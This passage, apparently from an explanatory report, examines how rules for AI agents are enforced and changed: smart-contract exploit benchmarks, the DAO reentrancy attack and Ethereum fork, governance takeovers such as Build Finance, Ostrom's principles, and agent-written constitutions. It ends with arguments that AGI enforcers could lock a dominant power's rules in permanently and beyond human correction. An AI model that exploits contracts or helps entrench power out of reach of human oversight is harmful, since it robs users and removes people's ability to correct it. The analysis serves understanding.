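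Defending contracts has proved harder. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 541 real attacks. The best agent scored 37.5% at finding the flaw and 43.7% at exploiting one whose location it already knew, but no agent reached 25% at repairing flaws. A repair had to stop the original attack without breaking ordinary transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept all the legitimate transactions working in only 1.1% of cases.

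AI auditors also raise many false alarms, according to earlier work reviewed in *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026). OpenAI found that agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw. This is a bigger problem for defenders, who have to find every flaw, than for thieves, who may need only one. Defenders' main advantage is that they can test a contract as often as they like before putting money in it. Testing beforehand matters because most contracts in Huang, Jiang and colleagues' collection had no built-in way to change their code afterwards.

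Formal verification offers stronger protection than testing because it proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every way people might use a program, not just the ways that were tried. For the factoring contract, one such property is that the contract can pay the seller only after a correct answer. For a trading system, one is that nobody can withdraw more than they are owed, whatever sequence of trades they make.

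A proof covers only the properties that somebody stated, and it won't reveal any that were left out. AI can help find missing properties. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a system that generated formal properties for smart contracts and found 12 previously unknown flaws. But a proof can't guarantee that an oracle supplies true data, and a contract that passes every check can still be vulnerable to frontrunning.

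Hyland-Wood and colleagues limit what their town's rules can express so that a software check always finishes and shows whether an entry follows them. Because of these limits, the rules cannot cover some harms, such as misleading messages.

### Standards for paying and identifying agents

Several standards for agents that buy and sell appeared in 2025. They mostly cover payment and identity, and leave others to ensure that the seller delivers.

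| Standard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| x402, from Coinbase | A website answers an agent's request with a price and provides the service once the agent has sent a signed payment | Whether the service is any good |
| AP2, from Google | Signed "mandates" record what a user has allowed an agent to buy | Whether the purchase was wise, and how to settle a dispute over the goods |
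| ERC-8004, a proposal for Ethereum | Public registries list agents, feedback about them and the results of outside checks | Whether the feedback is honest, and what happens to an agent that cheats |

Signatures in these systems can show that an account made a payment or that a user approved a purchase. But an agent that pays through x402 and receives a useless file has no automatic way to get its money back. Agents that want more protection can add an escrow contract, but they then need an oracle for anything the blockchain can't check. ERC-8004's feedback has a weakness similar to that of a group of oracle reporters, because one owner can register many agents and have them praise each other.

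## Can enforced rules be changed when they turn out wrong?

Validators normally run a contract's code even if it is faulty, but in 2016 Ethereum's users changed the blockchain's record to undo a theft.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its name stands for "decentralized autonomous organization", an organisation whose rules are a program. From April 2016, more than 18,000 people put in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency. They were to vote on which projects to fund.

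Investors could also withdraw their share, and in June somebody noticed that the withdrawal code did things in the wrong order. Fortune (2026) compares the fund to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands out the money and only then deducts it. In simplified form, the attack on a fund like this works as follows:

1. The attacker's program, which has 1 ether in the fund, asks to withdraw it.
2. The fund sees a balance of 1 and sends 1 ether.
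3. The payment triggers the attacker's program, which immediately asks for another withdrawal.
4. The fund hasn't updated the balance yet, so it still sees 1 and pays again.

A hundred rounds turn 1 ether into 100. The fund could have prevented this by setting the balance to zero before it paid. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth $55 million according to CoinDesk (2020) or roughly $60 million according to Fortune.

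People disagreed about whether this was theft. The DAO's published terms gave its code precedence over any description of it. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Many investors replied that the fund they had joined was meant to pay each member only its own share, and that a programming mistake didn't change this. Four years later, CoinDesk reported, the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer was still asking, "Is code law or do these systems serve human purposes?"

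The fund's own rules held the withdrawn ether in a new fund for about four weeks before anyone could spend it, which gave the investors some time. Ethereum's developers considered two remedies. Under a "soft fork", the computers that maintain the blockchain would have rejected any transaction that moved the ether. The developers dropped this plan after learning that attackers could use it to clog the network. Under a "hard fork", the computers would switch to new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network switched on 20 July 2016.

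A minority kept running the old software. Their blockchain became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether. That September, Fortune (2016) put Ethereum Classic's total value at $119 million and reported that the attacker held about 5% of its tokens.

The DAO's code did not provide for a fork. The fork happened because the people who ran the computers chose to run different software, and The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits it with establishing Ethereum's "social layer". People outside the code had the final authority, and those who disagreed could continue separately with a copy of the old record.

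They have used that authority sparingly. In 2016 Ethereum was worth only about $1.5 billion, so the attacker held enough ether to endanger the system. The Balancer theft of 2025 was about twice as large in dollars, but the network was by then worth hundreds of times as much, and Ethereum didn't reverse the theft. An agent that loses $100 to a faulty contract can't expect anyone to rewrite the blockchain to return the money.

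### Building in a way to change the rules

Programmers can now make a contract changeable from the start, usually by combining some of these methods:

| Method | What it makes possible | What agents can no longer count on |
|---|---|---|
| **Upgradeable contract.** One program holds the money and takes its rules from another, which an administrator can replace. | Repairing almost any flaw | That the rules they agreed to will still apply tomorrow |
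| **Time delay.** A change takes effect only after a set period, such as two days. | Inspecting a change and leaving before it applies | That anyone can repair a flaw quickly |
| **Emergency stop.** A chosen party can halt the contract at once. | Interrupting a theft or an obvious mistake | That payments and deliveries will happen on time |
| **Token vote.** People who hold the contract's tokens vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. | Making changes without a single administrator | That the people who decide will be the same people next month |

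An upgradeable contract without a delay requires about as much trust as an ordinary host. A dishonest administrator, or a thief who has stolen the administrator's key, can install rules that hand over all the money. A delay guards against this but also holds up urgent repairs. In the earlier example of forced delivery during an outage, if delivery is due today, a repair that takes effect in two days won't stop the agents from losing 15. Publishing the repair can also show thieves where the flaw is.

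An emergency stop would have saved the 15, but the seller shouldn't control it, because the seller could then halt any delivery that had become slightly unprofitable. A reasonable compromise is to let an outsider stop the contract for a few days but allow rule changes only through a delayed vote, so that the outsider can hold up a payment but can't take it.

The vote is also open to attack. Suppose a contract holds $500,000 and has 100,000 tokens, which sell for $4 each. If the owners of only 20,000 tokens usually vote, an attacker can buy slightly more than 20,000 tokens for about $80,000, outvote them, and award itself the $500,000. The purchases would push up the price, but the attacker could pay much more and still profit. Requiring the approval of half of all tokens would raise the attacker's cost to at least $200,000, but this still leaves a large profit, and honest members would rarely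 get enough votes to change anything.

Build Finance, a fund for blockchain ventures, suffered an attack of this kind in February 2022. One member gathered enough tokens to propose taking control of issuing new ones. The proposal failed the first time and passed the second. The member then issued more than a billion new tokens and sold off the fund's holdings, gaining about 160 ether, while the other members lost all say in the fund. Unlike the attack on The DAO, this one did not depend on a programming mistake, because the attacker used the contract's own rule for changing the rules.

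### Ostrom's principles for artificial agents

Some human communities have changed their own rules for generations without anyone seizing control of them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Japan that shared resources like pastures and irrigation water. Her *Beyond Markets and States*, revised from a 2009 lecture, also describes laboratory experiments in which people took too much from a shared resource when they were isolated and anonymous, but less once they could talk.

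Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting groups tended to follow:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities don't challenge the group's right to run itself.
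8. Large systems consist of smaller ones in layers.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), translated the first six of Ostrom's principles into logical rules that artificial agents can follow. They also used her distinction between three levels of rules. Operational rules cover daily business, such as how much water each farmer may take. Collective-choice rules govern how the group selects its operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part and how the group makes its collective-choice rules.

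Rules at higher levels are harder to change. Ostrom found that this made people's expectations more stable. A farmer might not know next month's water allowance, but would know how the group would decide it. A group of agents could similarly keep its voting procedure fixed while changing its allocation rule as often as needed.

In the model by Pitt and colleagues, agents request shares of a common resource and can vote to change how it is allocated. Suppose there are 10 units and three agents want 4 each. Under a queue, the first two get 4 each and the third gets nothing. If they vote to switch to equal rations, each gets 3.3. Monitors report the resource level at set intervals, so the agents can tell when it is running low and vote for a different method. They can also vote on whether new members are admitted automatically if they meet fixed criteria or at the discretion of an agent called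 the gatekeeper.

The agents can only choose from methods the designer has listed. This limit protects them from a proposal like the one that ruined Build Finance, but it doesn't help if no listed method suits the situation. Pitt and colleagues also left out constitutional rules, so the agents couldn't replace the "head", the agent that runs the votes and carries out the allocation.

In their simulations, institutions that followed Ostrom's principles lasted longer and kept more members. They conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to endure, but that claim is too strong for institutions outside the model. No external authority existed in the simulation, so the seventh principle held automatically, and the model left out the eighth.

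### Software that notices a failing rule

Members of a group may not realise that a rule is causing their problems. In 2020 Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz proposed having software look for links between rules and problems while the system runs. The designer states an overall goal, and the software records how often the system meets it when agents obey each rule and when they break it. It stores these relationships in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. It then adjusts the penalties, predicting how agents will respond from an estimate of their preferences. In tests in a traffic simulator, the software quickly found the best set of penalties.

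Suppose the goal is to keep a road free of jams, and the software collects these figures about a speed limit:

| Conditions | No jam when drivers obey | No jam when drivers speed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 80% | 40% |
| Light traffic | 90% | 90% |

The speed limit helps prevent jams in heavy traffic, so if many drivers ignore it then, the software should raise the fine. In light traffic the limit doesn't help prevent jams, so the software could lower the fine. But the designer's goal didn't include preventing crashes. If the limit also prevents crashes in light traffic, software that measures only jams will weaken a useful rule.

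The method needs some drivers to break the limit, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. This is another reason to leave some rules breakable. Software that blocks a forbidden action can count the attempts, but nobody learns what would have happened if one had gone through. A rule enforced this way can therefore stay in force long after it stops being useful without producing any evidence against it.

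### Constitutions that agents write themselves

Agents built on language models can write new rules instead of choosing from a list. *Can AI agents make law?* has agents draft a constitution for themselves, partly to see what the text reveals about the values of the models that wrote it. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested how well self-written rules work.

Six agents running GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each had 10 tokens per round, and agents could pay to punish one another. After every ten rounds, the poorest agent was eliminated.

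In one version, the agents started with a blank constitution. Every ten rounds they saw a summary of the results, proposed up to two amendments each, and adopted those that won a majority. In another version, they received a fixed constitution that a search program had evolved beforehand by altering rules, running the game and keeping what scored well. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) introduced this kind of search, which produces a ranked list of rules in ordinary language. The rules in the best constitution for this game were to contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token punishing an agent that had contributed less, and announce each round that one would contribute fully.

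The search for rules used a pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules. The score in the table rises with earnings and survival, falls with punishment, and has a maximum of about 0.6.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents write their own | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
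| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At 0.75, agents that contribute everything turn 10 tokens into 7.5, so they would all do better to keep their tokens. The evolved constitution still told them to contribute, and it went from best to worst. The score probably understates the damage, because it compares earnings with what full contribution would bring and gives no credit for earning more. (That benchmark falls with the multiplier, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

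These constitutions were text in the agents' instructions, and no software enforced them. The evolved one failed because agents followed it even when it no longer made sense. A written rule can therefore be almost as rigid as code if agents are obedient. The search program could detect a bad rule through its score, but nothing checked whether the rules still worked after the search ended.

The agents that wrote their own rules did better than agents with no constitution at every multiplier. But the multiplier stayed the same throughout each game and the agents knew its value, so they showed only that they could write rules for known, fixed conditions. Noticing that an existing rule no longer works is harder, and other experiments give some reason to doubt that these agents would do it. Huang and colleagues' fishing agents seldom renegotiated inefficient contracts, and the Claude agents in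 *Emergence World* voted for nearly everything.

The agents' rules were also weak on enforcement. Across 30 runs in three games, the agents never proposed paying to punish each other. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. One rule set a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but it relied on agents to comply. Niranjani and colleagues think a group is reluctant to write penalties that might fall on its own members. A simpler possibility is that the lack of punishment is specific to this model, the only one they tested. They suggest evolving an initial constitution and then letting the agents amend it. This would give agents a tested way to deal with cheats and still let them drop it when it does harm.

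### Could AI make rules permanent?

Most institutions change eventually, even if nobody amends their rules, because the people who run them die, disagree or lose power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove these sources of change. An institution might then keep the same goals for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The argument has three main steps:

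1. **Preserve the meaning of the rules.** A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about cases it doesn't cover. The world power could instead store an AGI that understands the constitution and can judge new cases. Copies in many places, with software to correct errors, would keep it intact.
2. **Keep the enforcers loyal.** AI systems that share the goal of upholding the constitution would replace human officials and soldiers. These systems might drift as they learn, so the institution would regularly reload the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
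3. **Prevent disruption.** A power with no serious rivals could watch for rebellion, survive natural disasters and eventually spread into space.

Finnveden's rough calculation for storage assumes five copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost on any given day, and that the institution replaces lost copies within a day. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five on the same day is 1 in 10¹⁵, or about 0.04% over a billion years (365 billion days). Storage is therefore unlikely to be the weak point, although a war or a deliberate attack could destroy all the copies together.

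The DAO's investors got their money back because the people who ran Ethereum's computers could refuse to run the old code. The second step would remove that safeguard, because AI enforcers with the goal of upholding the constitution would not refuse. People who disagreed might have no other system to move to.

MacAskill adds that a government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has only a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fail. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

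The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the risk would fall like this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias responding to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values. Software can also be copied forever, but in practice it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson also thinks that competition between many powers is more likely than one of them taking over the world. Reloading an original AGI addresses the drift in values, since no firm or nation has ever been able to consult its founders that way, but it doesn't address competition, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that rival powers could prevent lock-in.

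A preserved AGI may also not judge new situations correctly. Over millions of years it would meet arguments and technologies that its designers never imagined, and a clever but mistaken argument could exploit a flaw in its reasoning. The original copy would have the same flaw, so checking against it wouldn't help. A very cautious institution could forbid its AI systems to consider such arguments at all. This would make it stable but unable to discover its own mistakes, and the resulting harm could be enormous.

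Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or desirable, and they assume that people can work out how to give AI the goals they intend. Even sympathetic writers regard the case as incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's argument that this century could be the most important in history.

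One proposed safeguard is to make a few rules permanent, such as those that protect free debate and stop any country from becoming too powerful, and let people change everything else. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" because it uses a small amount of lock-in to prevent a larger one. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to enforce such rules worldwide could also impose its own values. That authority would be a far more valuable takeover target than Build Finance's token vote, and nobody outside it would be strong enough to reverse a takeover.
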